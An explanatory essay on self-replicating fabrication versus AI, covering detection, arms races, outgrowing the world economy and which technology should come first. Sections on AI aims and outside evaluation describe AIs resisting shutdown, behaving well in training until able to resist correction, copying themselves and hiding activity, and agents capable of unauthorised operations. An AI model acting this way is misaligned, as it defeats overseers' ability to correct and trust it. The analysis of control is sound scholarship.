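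Machines that floated in the air and ran on sunlight would be harder to detect. Freitas calculated that about three and a half hours would pass between the first reliable sign, a 1 per cent dimming of the sun, and complete darkness. He still concluded that every scenario allowed early detection, since more sensitive dust monitors could find the machines sooner. But no government could develop a response in a few hours, so the defences would have to be in place already.

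Freitas recommended continuous infrared surveillance from satellites, long-term research on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage for themselves. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted people to give up nanotechnology altogether, objected that a planet-wide defence would itself be too dangerous to use.

The time available for a response depends mainly on how quickly the machines double in number. Suppose a government needs 30 days to act. In that time, machines that double every year would increase by 6 per cent, Autofacs that double every five weeks would multiply by 1.8, and machines that double every day would multiply about a billionfold.

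### Factories that cannot live in the wild

Freitas thought that grey goo was very unlikely to arise by accident, because a machine that could eat the living world would take a long and deliberate effort to design. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, by Chris Phoenix and Drexler, then argued that nobody needs to build anything like it. Drexler (2004) summarises the paper's message in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, saying that systems that do not replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing. A free-living replicator has to find and digest raw materials, power itself and carry its own plans. A factory that receives purified chemicals through a pipe and electricity through a cable needs none of these abilities.

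Such factories could still multiply quickly. Freitas and Merkle describe a method called exponential assembly, in which tiny robot arms on two surfaces build more arms, doubling their number until the surfaces are full. The arms need ready-made parts, outside power and a stream of control signals from a computer, so they stop if someone turns off the signal. Sending the instructions from outside is called a broadcast architecture.

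Dependence on supplied parts is a good answer to the fear of accidents. But greater closure makes a factory harder to control, because nobody can withhold an input that the factory makes for itself. An Autofac stops multiplying when its starter packs of electronics run out, but a larger version with its own chip plant would not. Owners who wanted faster or cheaper growth would have a reason to remove the dependence, and an attacker would have a stronger one.

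### Misuse and arms races

Many of these writers worried more about deliberate misuse than about accidents. Drexler complained in 2004 that talk of grey goo had diverted attention from serious issues such as strategic competition.

Ben Snodin, who studied the subject at the think tank Rethink Priorities, thinks that cheap general-purpose factories could give ordinary people the means to make extremely destructive weapons (*My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, 2022). Even if governments prevented that, states might build weapons more likely than today's to cause a global catastrophe. But he also thinks states might replace nuclear weapons with something more useful to them and less dangerous to everyone else, and he is very unsure whether the overall effect would be good or bad.

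Probably only a few groups would be involved at first, with more joining over time. Snodin expects advanced nanotechnology to need so much research that the work would be obvious for many years, with companies and universities taking part, as in AI. Even a secret government project would leave signs, such as relevant scientists who suddenly stop publishing. He says he could be wrong mainly if the engineering proves much easier than it looks or if AI speeds it up.

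Once the first factories worked, they could spread widely by copying themselves. *One NanoDream, Deconstructed*, a 1996 mailing-list post, lists the conditions for this. The device would have to be smaller than a house and copy itself in less than a year using what an acre of land provides, and copyright on the design could not be strictly enforced. Almost everyone with an acre could then have one within a hundred copying times. The copyright condition is legal rather than technical, so governments might slow the spread by controlling designs, although people already copy software and films illegally on a huge scale.

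An arms race between armies with nanofactories would be unusually tense. In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky points out that a laboratory report of a battery that is 50 per cent better hardly matters today, because someone must build a factory before anyone can use it. If every army had nanofactories, generals might have only minutes to decide what to do before their rivals' weapons contained the new battery.

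Some people therefore wanted to stop the research. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, describes Joy's proposal to relinquish the technology and a call by the campaign group ETC for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until safety issues had been dealt with. Freitas and Merkle replied that a ban would fail and would mostly hold back the responsible groups working on defences. But if Snodin is right that development would take years of visible work, inspectors could enforce a ban fairly well at first, though enforcement would become much harder once a finished factory could fit in a van.

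Ordinary robots are harder to hide, since they need mines, ports and power stations. They could still upset the balance of power, and other countries might be unable to prevent this even if they saw it happening. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that authoritarian countries might expand faster than democracies because they can reinvest more of their output and ignore environmental rules.

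### Why aims make AI different

A replicator copies itself until something stops it. Because it has no aims, it behaves the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it, and a new defence may work against it indefinitely unless people redesign it.

An AI can pursue an aim without having feelings, in the sense that it chooses actions likely to bring about a result and changes its plan when something gets in the way. If its task is to finish a research project, being switched off would prevent that, and a sufficiently capable AI could take this into account.

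*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a badly behaved AI model with a faulty car. At present, a developer can withdraw the model and correct it, as a carmaker recalls a car. Unlike a faulty car, a more capable AI whose aims conflicted with people's might deliberately behave well in training and afterwards, until it had enough power to resist correction.

An AI's aims therefore affect the answers to the other questions. An AI could hide its activity from outsiders, look for another supply of a scarce input, or copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to stop it. Safety tests also become less informative, because an AI with good aims and an AI waiting to act on bad ones would both behave well during the test.

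A replicator has no aims of its own, but people can supply them, and a determined attacker could keep changing the machines to defeat each defence. He would work at human speed, though, and other people could find and arrest him. AI could be easier to control in one respect, because an AI with the right aims could report its own faults, stop when asked and watch other AIs, whereas a replicator can never help its owners to control it. Control over AI depends heavily on whether developers can give it such aims and tell whether they have succeeded.

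### Chips are easier to count than ideas

AI's physical inputs are easier to monitor than those of most dangerous technologies. Very few factories make the most advanced chips, and all of them buy lithography machines from one company, ASML. A large data centre takes many months to build, is visible to satellites and may use hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Governments can count the chips, inspect the data centres and restrict exports, as the United States already does with AI chips.

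None of this shows how good the software is. With r at its middle estimate of 1.2, a company's software could become about a thousand times as efficient in 13 months on the same chips and electricity, and inspectors outside would see no change. They also couldn't easily tell whether the company was using its chips to answer customers' questions or to do research on the next model.

Better software also weakens limits on hardware. If the computation needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, then after three years a developer could stay within a fixed legal limit and train a model that would have required 27 times that limit at the start. To hold capability steady, a government would have to cut the limit each year to a third of its previous level. Older chips that had been too weak to train dangerous models would also become adequate for it.

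The alternative is to let outsiders into the companies, which several began to do in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the raw text they produced while reasoning. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), agents at all four companies could have started small unauthorised operations of their own, but were not yet competent enough to do meaningful damage.

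This is mixed evidence about control. It shows that companies will let evaluators see things no satellite could detect, and that people could still have dealt with a disobedient agent in early 2026. But much of the safety came from the agents' incompetence, and that protection disappears as AI improves. The assessment covered only four weeks. If software efficiency doubled every two months, it would be eight times as high after six months.

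Evaluators also depend on what a company chooses to show them. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that automated research by its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe. The evidence included five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's own internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark the conclusions that rest on private evidence, but readers cannot check them. In its report on the four companies, METR says it has noted every removal of information that mattered to its conclusions.

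Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and interpret the results without the owner's help, but an evaluator who wants to know how fast an AI company's software is improving needs the company's records, its models and usually its staff. A company that was secretly far ahead would have the strongest reason to refuse to cooperate.

### Could one group pull ahead?

Outsiders can inspect a company or threaten to cut off its supplies only while they remain stronger than it is. In blog posts in 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated whether a single group could overtake everyone else.

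In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had used computers to take over the world, given that computers help people build better computers. He thought the reason was dependence on suppliers. A company with brilliant software still has to buy chips and electricity, and it cannot make either better or cheaper, so its improvements build on one another only in the work it does itself. A nanofactory that made its own parts and solar cells would bring most of the supply chain inside one organisation, and each improvement could then speed up the next.

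Yudkowsky thought a small lead in nanotechnology would not always be decisive. Machines might make 25 per cent of their own parts, then 50, then 90, with rivals close behind at every stage. The first group to reach full self-replication would still have to design weapons or some other means of governing. He worried more about a race in which research was also automated. At the speed he imagined for uploaded researchers, a 50-minute lead would be worth almost a year of their work, enough time to find another improvement before anyone else had the first. He concluded that races become less stable as competitors depend less on other people, though he did not rule out stability.

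In *Selections from my 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky"*, Hanson answered that futurists expect far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. He suggested that people picture a self-sufficient tribe because that is how their ancestors lived. In the full essay, he explained that goods travel across the world at great expense because specialists who work near one another improve so much faster. Regions cut off from the rest of the world used to grow more slowly. He added that self-sufficient colonies would be easier to found in Antarctica than in space, and hardly anyone wants to found them even there.

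Hanson argued that one group could take over only if it could keep improving its technology by itself, and by enough to overpower everyone else. He knew of no technology that met these conditions. He also denied that production always becomes more local. In a passage quoted in the Seasteading Institute's *Local production (not always)*, he says people had generalised too much from the personal computer, and that computing was already becoming less local again. AI has continued that trend, since it runs mostly in enormous data centres on chips from a worldwide supply chain.

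Hanson and Yudkowsky's views had been closer in 1999. That September, Yudkowsky told Hanson he expected a sudden takeover to need at least a small country or a very large corporation, and more probably a large country. He thought a small laboratory could not do it unless AI could already do part of the design work when assemblers arrived. When Hanson wondered why people's intuitions differed so much, Yudkowsky suggested that they were imagining different technologies.

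Much of the dispute depends on how much a small producer can make without trade. Suppose a group with a thousandth of the world's output stops trading, while everyone else doubles their output every 15 years, the rate Hanson gives for the 20th century.

| Doubling time of the isolated group | Time until it matches the rest of the world |
|---|---|
| 20 years | Never |
| 5 years | 75 years |
| 1 year | 11 years |
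| 1 month | 10 months |

Hanson expected isolation to be so costly that a group would be in the top row. Yudkowsky's nanofactory would put a group in the bottom row or beyond. An Autofac that needed imported electronics would not belong in the table, because outsiders could stop its growth by refusing to sell it those parts.

One reader of Hanson's post thought that isolated groups were the wrong thing to worry about, because a company such as Google can buy whatever it likes from the rest of the world and keep its own improvements secret. This describes AI companies well, since they buy chips and electricity from outsiders but keep much of what they learn to themselves. Such a company could pull ahead without being self-sufficient, although its suppliers could still halt its expansion if they noticed in time.

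### The same question about countries

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, returns to the problem with a model in which growth accelerates as an economy gets larger. Output follows

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. Here the larger one grows faster. If one bloc starts with 60 per cent of output and the other with 40, and they do not trade, the leader has about 86 per cent by the time its output has grown tenfold and 98 per cent by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

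Trade changes the result, because countries that trade with one another grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow such a bloc, the United States would first have to produce more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI might make this possible, since Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

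He also addresses Hanson's point that no country is self-sufficient. Without ASML, for example, America would have to rediscover how to make the best lithography machines. If cutting off trade reduced a country's output to a third, making up the loss would take 1.6 doublings. That is about 48 years if output doubles every 30 years, 19 months if every year, and 11 days if every week. So the faster the growth, the less this dependence on trade protects the rest of the world.

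The spread of technology is a stronger safeguard against one country outgrowing the rest. Followers can copy what a leader had to invent. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 drew on training techniques developed in America. Foreign engineers can take apart any robot they buy to learn how it works. American AI companies would also compete to sell advice to factories in countries such as Germany, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside America. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

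A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected secrets to become much easier to keep once AIs did the research, because no employee would know enough to leak them and no spy could join a team of AIs. If so, even a small country with a long enough head start might win, unless others attacked it or imposed a strong embargo. But it would still need to use its AI to build factories. If that took years and software progress levelled off in the meantime, other countries could develop equally good AI before the leader's industry had outgrown theirs.

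A single company would find it harder. Davidson imagines one with a monopoly on advanced AI and $1 trillion of machinery, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company's machines doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If they doubled every year, it would take almost nine years to pass $400 trillion, during which its rivals could catch up and its government could intervene. Davidson thought it unlikely but plausible that a company would outgrow the rest of the world this way, and later decided it was more plausible if rapid software progress came first, because better AI could shorten the doubling time.

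### When the routes mix

The two routes could combine in several ways, and the combination matters more for control than which one started first.

| | Factory that needs supplied parts | Free-living replicator | AI in human-run data centres | AI with its own factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see it? | Yes, from its supplies and power use | Usually, but perhaps late | The buildings, but not the software | Probably, if the factories are large |
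| Does it need scarce inputs? | Yes | Few | Chips, power and maintenance | Few |
| How many groups can do it? | Many, once designs spread | Few at first, but one release is enough | A few at the frontier | Perhaps only one |
| Can people stop it? | Yes, by cutting off supplies | Only with defences ready | Yes, if they notice and agree | Perhaps only by force |
| Does it pursue aims? | No | No | Possibly | Possibly |

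An AI that relies on human-run factories is fairly easy to stop, even if its aims are bad. Technicians can refuse to repair the cooling system, and chipmakers can stop deliveries. The transition to robots should also be gradual at first, because people would have to build the first ones. But cutting off an AI that ran hospitals, banks and power grids would severely disrupt them, so a government might hesitate until it was sure something was wrong. Workers taking instructions from an AI by phone might also each make one harmless part without learning what the whole machine was for.

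An AI with its own factories would no longer need anyone's cooperation. It would probably stop depending on people gradually, one input at a time, with advanced chips among the last. While its robots still needed chips from a human-run factory, a chip embargo could prevent it from adding more robots but would not disable those already at work. An embargo would do the most good early, when there were few robots and the danger was least obvious.

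Even a perfectly obedient AI would not solve the whole problem. Davidson considers a small group that seizes power in a country and uses obedient AIs to run its government and economy. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. Obedient AIs and robots could do all of those jobs, so the group would have complete control of the technology and nobody else could restrain the group.

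## Which technology should come first

Fabrication might be safer if AI came first, because a powerful AI might be able to build defences against self-copying machines before anyone could misuse them. Bostrom argued for this order in the early 2000s, when some forecasters expected nanotechnology to arrive first.

### Differential technological development

Differential technological development means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. The term comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous.

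Bostrom wanted to speed up defensive technologies and delay dangerous ones. He preferred this to bans because he thought nobody could reliably stop a technology with large commercial value, unless it needed rare materials or large factories. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since a few violations do little harm. But a single group that broke a ban on free-living replicators could cause a catastrophe. He therefore wanted defences in place before many countries could make replicators. In biology, the same policy would speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

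Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that people can tell which technologies are protective. He gives five examples on which well-informed people disagree:

- Nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike can devastate another country, but they may also deter anyone from starting a nuclear war.
- A missile shield protects a country, but it could also make that country more willing to attack, because it would have less to fear from retaliation.
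- Brain–computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or they might give companies and governments power over people's minds.
- Vaccines save lives, but an army that had vaccinated its own side could use the disease as a weapon.
- Geoengineering could limit climate change, but Bostrom later warned against forms that would let one person drastically alter the climate.

Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance, and he finds existing technologies such as flame-retardant building materials easy to classify. The long-term effects of new technologies are harder to judge. He recommends that several independent groups assess each technology and repeat the assessment regularly. He also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition seems to have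 held back some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop.

Bostrom's main example of a protective technology was superintelligence. Nielsen suspects few people would agree today. He wonders whether opinions simply follow the danger that gets the most attention, which was nanotechnology in 2002 and AI in 2024.

### One danger or two

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) reasoned that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually. If superintelligence came first, it could advise governments about nanotechnology and shorten the period between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences. Nanotechnology, if it came first, would do little to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom concluded that people would have to survive both dangers if nanotechnology came first, but perhaps only the dangers of superintelligence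 if that came first. He recommended developing superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

Bostrom was especially worried that replicators might be easier to build than defences against them. In one of his scenarios, a laboratory has just built the first assembler, and designs for destructive replicators are already on the internet. He thought responsible countries would then have to restrict assemblers everywhere, by force if necessary, until someone had built a defence. A superintelligence that could design the defence quickly might make these restrictions unnecessary.

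Suppose, for illustration, that each technology has a 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, and that a superintelligence that does no harm itself would remove the danger from fabrication.

- If fabrication comes first, civilisation survives both dangers with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent.
- If AI comes first, civilisation survives with probability 80 per cent.

More generally, let n be the danger from fabrication, a the danger from AI if it comes first, and b the danger from AI if it comes later. The chance of survival is 1 − a if AI comes first and (1 − n)(1 − b) if fabrication does. AI first is therefore safer when

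n > (a − b)/(1 − b).

If waiting makes no difference to the danger from AI, a equals b and the right-hand side is zero. Any danger from fabrication, however small, then favours AI first.

### If waiting makes AI safer

If fabrication comes first, researchers might use the extra time to make AI safer. If they halved its danger from 20 to 10 per cent, the chance of survival would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, which is still lower than the 80 per cent for AI first. Even if they made AI perfectly safe, fabrication first would only match AI first, because people would still have to survive the 20 per cent danger from fabrication.

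The preference reverses if fabrication is less dangerous or AI is more dangerous. If waiting cuts the AI danger from 20 to 10 per cent, fabrication first is better when n is below 0.1/0.9, or about 11 per cent. In the table, n stays at 20 per cent and waiting halves the AI danger, whatever its starting value.

| Danger from AI if it comes first | Survival, AI first | Survival, fabrication first |
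|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 76% |
| 20% | 80% | 72% |
| 33⅓% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 20% | 48% |

Two people could therefore agree about nanotechnology and about how much waiting helps, but still disagree about which technology should come first because one thinks AI is much more dangerous than the other does.

Bostrom allowed one exception to his preferred order. If uploading human minds is a safer way to reach superintelligence than AI, nanotechnology might be worth having first because it would make uploading much easier. But it could also make AI more dangerous because powerful nanocomputers might let careless developers create AI by brute force. If this raised the AI risk from 20 to 30 per cent, the chance of survival in the fabrication-first order would fall to 56 per cent.

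These examples treat fabrication as a one-time risk, but the risk would probably build up for as long as replicators existed without good defences. A risk of 2 per cent a year adds up to about 20 per cent over 11 years but only about 4 per cent over two, so the order matters much less if superintelligence follows fabrication quickly.

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) compares the danger from other sources, which accumulates every year, with the one-off danger of launching superintelligence. Binder assumes that a safe launch would end the yearly danger. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly danger. If the AI danger starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best time to launch is after a little over two years when the yearly danger is 2 per cent, and after 29 years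 when it is 0.1 per cent. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble.

The 64 per cent figure is also correct only if the two dangers are independent. They may not be, because a world careful enough to survive nanofactories would probably be careful with AI too. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is careful and faces no danger, or careless and faces a 40 per cent danger from each technology. The average danger from each is still 20 per cent, but the chance of surviving both rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6², or 68 per cent. This is closer to the 80 per cent chance of surviving the AI danger alone, but the chance of surviving both can never be higher than that, because it includes surviving AI.

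### Would a superintelligence protect people?

Bostrom's argument depends most on the assumption that a superintelligence would reduce the danger from fabrication. Nielsen objects that a superintelligence would increase the danger if it helped attackers more than defenders. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) argues that this could happen even if AI did exactly what its users wanted, because any deep understanding of nature has both good and harmful uses. AI could discover new dangers faster than institutions can organise the society-wide action that defences often require.

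He compares the problem to fire. People dealt with fire by changing building materials, installing alarms and enforcing fire codes, not by making matches safe, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. He thinks an AI that follows its users' wishes is like a safe match, because somebody else will soon build an AI without the safeguards.

In the example, let m be the danger from fabrication that remains after a superintelligence arrives. AI first then gives a survival chance of 0.8 × (1 − m). If waiting doesn't make AI safer, AI first is better as long as m is below 20 per cent, so any reduction in the fabrication danger is enough. If waiting would halve the AI danger, AI first is better only if the superintelligence cuts the fabrication danger by more than half. Nielsen fears that a superintelligence might instead raise the fabrication danger.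 If it rose to 30 per cent, AI first would give a survival chance of only 56 per cent.

Bostrom was thinking of a different kind of AI, a first superintelligence that might have no rivals and be able to block anyone who tried to interfere with its goals. It could set up defences without waiting for every government to agree. This makes protection more plausible, but an AI powerful enough to stop everyone else's weapons could also override everyone's objections. Bostrom recognised that its makers might give it the wrong goal by mistake, or design it to serve only themselves.

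J. Storrs Hall, writing for the Foresight Institute, thought AI could supply judgement as well as power. Opponents of new technology say that giving it to humanity is like giving loaded guns to children, and Hall argued that AI is the one technology that could give the children "an adult". He saw some truth in the comparison, because people could have used nuclear power to provide clean energy for everyone but built enough weapons to destroy themselves. Nanotechnology could likewise leave the world with nanoweapons but no nanofactories.

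A nanofactory makes whatever its instructions describe, whereas an AI could recognise a design as a weapon and refuse to help. But people have to create such an AI first, and Hall's condition that they "build it right" includes the whole problem of giving AI good aims.

Judgement also conflicts with obedience. An AI that always obeys makes its owners more powerful but leaves the final judgement to them. An AI that can overrule its owners could prevent a foolish war, but its owners could not correct it if its judgement was bad. An AI that could refuse orders but not take control might be a reasonable compromise, though it would offer little protection against a rival whose AI obeyed every order.

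### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

Eliezer Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion before Bostrom and tried to act on it. In March 1999 he told the Extropians mailing list that humanity had at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself to a superhuman level, but he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He thought the war could come as early as 2003, and that his own AI project could not succeed before 2006 on the most optimistic estimate.

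Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, turned this forecast into a strategy. He estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and none of the others came first: about 2010 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading. He thought extra effort could speed up AI fairly easily, but uploading was too far away to catch up with nanotechnology. He therefore set a target of 2010 for AI, and preferably 2005.

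He proposed that volunteers develop an open-source design for AI, and that a new industry use it to make tools for programmers. A non-profit Singularity Institute would fund the central work and rent supercomputers for the final program. He and his supporters founded the institute in July 2000, and it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In case nanotechnology came first, he suggested designing survival stations in space, preparing a crude AI to run on nanocomputers, and storing AI research in Australia, which might survive a nuclear war.

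His hurry affected his attitude to safety. He wrote that people could not afford to be "picky" about what kind of singularity they got. He wanted supporters to resist AI regulation and evade any that passed. He also worried that the institute's directors might lose their nerve at the last moment or insist on safety rules he considered unworkable, so he wanted engineers to make the final decisions. These positions made some sense if every year of delay brought the world closer to extinction.

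Den Otter, another member of the list, replied that Yudkowsky overestimated nanotechnology, which was "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and underestimated the threat from superintelligence. His assessment has held up better than Yudkowsky's forecast, although den Otter's plan was to move to Mars and delay the singularity until he could become superintelligent himself.

The war did not happen, because the technology for it never arrived. Yudkowsky had given a 95 per cent chance that the technology would arrive between 2002 and 2020.

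Yudkowsky also changed his mind about AI, and by December 2004 he was calling his earlier belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They think building superintelligence now would almost certainly end in doom. On that view, a in the formula is close to 1, and waiting is better for almost any value of n, provided it makes AI even moderately safer.

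Haste would have been sensible if Yudkowsky had been right in 1999 about both the war and the AI. But if he had met his target, he would have launched a technology he now considers lethal in order to get it built before nanotechnology, which was not coming. *The Plan to Singularity* advises against this kind of planning when small changes in the forecast would change the advice, a rule that might have warned him. His advice depended on the very uncertain date of nanotechnology, and if that date had been a decade or two later, there would have been no reason to hurry.

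No one chose the order in which the technologies have developed. AI moved ahead because its developers could buy better chips every year and sell what they made, while diamond experiments stalled over damaged microscope tips. In a July 1999 exchange on the same list, Yudkowsky had argued that holding these technologies back for decades would be about as hard as ending all war and drug use. The philosopher Toby Ord is more hopeful about holding back AI. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he believes the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because gradual progress would make the danger visible in existing systems.

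### Now that AI leads

Bostrom's preferred order now looks likely even if AI slows down a lot, so his original argument gives much less reason to hurry than it did in 2003. By the formula, a delay that reduced the AI danger from 20 to 18 per cent would be worthwhile if the chance of a fabrication catastrophe during the delay was below 2.4 per cent. With no molecular factory in sight, a delay of a few years probably meets that condition. But other dangers also count, and Nielsen thinks fairly small groups could already use bioengineering to cause enormous destruction.

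Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, still favours moving fairly quickly, but mainly for a different reason. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Launching it immediately then increases their life expectancy if (1 − a) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any AI danger (a) below 97 per cent.

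That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If safety research continues, waiting may be better than either. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the AI danger today and r is the rate at which it falls. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

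| AI danger today | Danger falls 1% a year | Danger falls 10% a year | Danger falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

People gain little by waiting when safety improves very slowly, unless the danger is extreme, and they don't need to wait long when it improves very quickly.

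In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety improves fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the system itself instead of guessing what it will be like. He therefore recommends an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in which developers reach that point quickly and then pause, usually for months or a few years, before full deployment.

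The results depend heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people already alive. With an AI danger of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a wait of eight months. Binder's rule ignores ordinary deaths from old age, so it gave 29 years for the same AI danger when the only risk from waiting was a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe. Someone who cares mainly about future generations should therefore be willing to wait much longer. In a preface to the online version, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse this view too but left it for future work. Bostrom's paper has angered some readers. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

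Nanotechnology still affects these calculations because it could change the yearly risk. If its arrival raised that risk from 0.1 per cent to 2 per cent, the best wait under Binder's rule would fall from 29 years to about two. A government that wanted more time to make AI safe would then have a reason to delay dangerous forms of fabrication too.

Bostrom doubts that anyone fully controls the timing of AI, and he says his models don't by themselves support a particular policy. He compares three kinds of pause:

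- A leading company could use up its lead on extra safety work. The pause would end by itself when a competitor caught up, so it could not become permanent, but present leads are only a few months.
- A government could impose a moratorium. This could last longer, but it might push the work into military projects or other countries.
- Countries could agree on an international ban. If they enforced it well, it would prevent development from simply moving elsewhere, but it might never end, and the enforcement system could become oppressive.

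A pause could also go wrong if it stopped AI research but not chip production. By the time it ended, developers would have far more computing power, and AI might then improve much more suddenly than it would have without a pause. Yudkowsky and Soares try to avoid this by including computing infrastructure as well as research in their proposal.

Delaying a particular physical technology is easier when its dangerous form is separate from its useful one. Freitas's proposed moratorium on machines that forage for themselves would barely affect manufacturers, since factories don't need to forage. Bostrom's 2002 proposal for assemblers would also have allowed some uses, under thorough monitoring, until defences were ready.

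Biology is harder to divide in this way. Nielsen says the developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic data, left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. He expects others could easily undo this precaution with further training, and some would have good reasons to, because gene therapies use viruses that can enter human cells.

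## What each route implies for forecasting

Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build AI in 1999, and Bostrom recommended developing it quickly in 2003, partly because forecasters expected molecular manufacturing soon. It did not arrive, and the dates people predicted for it were much less accurate than the dates the same people predicted for AI.

### The old dates

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argued that nanotechnology and AI could each lead to the other. He expected nanotechnology to come first, with full molecular manufacturing around 2025 and human-level AI around 2029. By late 2026 no one had built a molecular assembler, but AI had advanced so far that his 2029 date no longer looks optimistic.

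Bradbury repeated the 2010 date for diamond-building assemblers in the discussion that Fabulich started, but only conditionally. His own forecast was that he would be very surprised if large companies such as IBM had not demonstrated prototypes of molecular computers by 2008. Laboratories built molecular switches and small memories, but computers still run on silicon.

J. Storrs Hall did better when he guessed, writing for the Foresight Institute around 2009, that real AI was about a decade off and real nanotechnology a decade after that. His longer forecast there, in *Singularity part 4*, put nanomachinery in 2030 or even 2040. He thought a large effort trying many approaches at once might produce laboratory prototypes within ten years, but he didn't expect anyone to pay for one. He expected researchers to find the "secret trick" of AI, the way a mind extends itself, within a decade, and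 he expected AI to put significant pressure on the economy by 2030.

The methods behind today's AI do date largely from the 2010s. Hall also gave good reasons for his forecast. He expected cheaper computers to let more people experiment and useful AI to attract investment. Oddly, he thought the goal of nanotechnology was better understood than that of AI.

Hall's forecast for desktop fabricators in *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision* was less successful. He expected people to experiment with them in the 2010s as they had with personal computers in the 1980s, and he saw a fairly straightforward path from there to nanofactories. Hobbyists did buy a lot of 3D printers, but the printers still can't make their own motors or electronics.

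| Forecaster | Fabrication | AI | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | 2010 | 2020 | Both dates too early, fabrication wrongly first |
| The founder Bradbury mentioned, 2000 | 2010 | No date | At least 16 years too early |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2025 | 2029 | Fabrication too early and wrongly first, AI date still open |
| Hall, about 2009 | About 2029 | About 2019 | Right order, AI somewhat early, fabrication date open but unlikely |

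### Why the fabrication dates were too early

Every fabrication date in the table that has already passed was too early. On Soft Machines, Jones gives different explanations for the slow progress, but under any of them the forecasters had no measured trend to extend. AI forecasters could at least plot the falling price of computation. Advocates of assemblers could calculate how fast a finished assembler would work, but they could not use that to estimate how long building the first one would take.

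Extrapolating from the experimental record would have given much later dates. Snodin guessed in 2022 that 35 years of research had covered perhaps 10 per cent of the distance to atomically precise manufacturing. At that pace, the rest would take another 315 years. Progress could speed up, but Hanson also guessed in 2013 that it would take 100 to 300 years. Snodin added that the first steps have few commercial uses, so companies have little reason to fund them.

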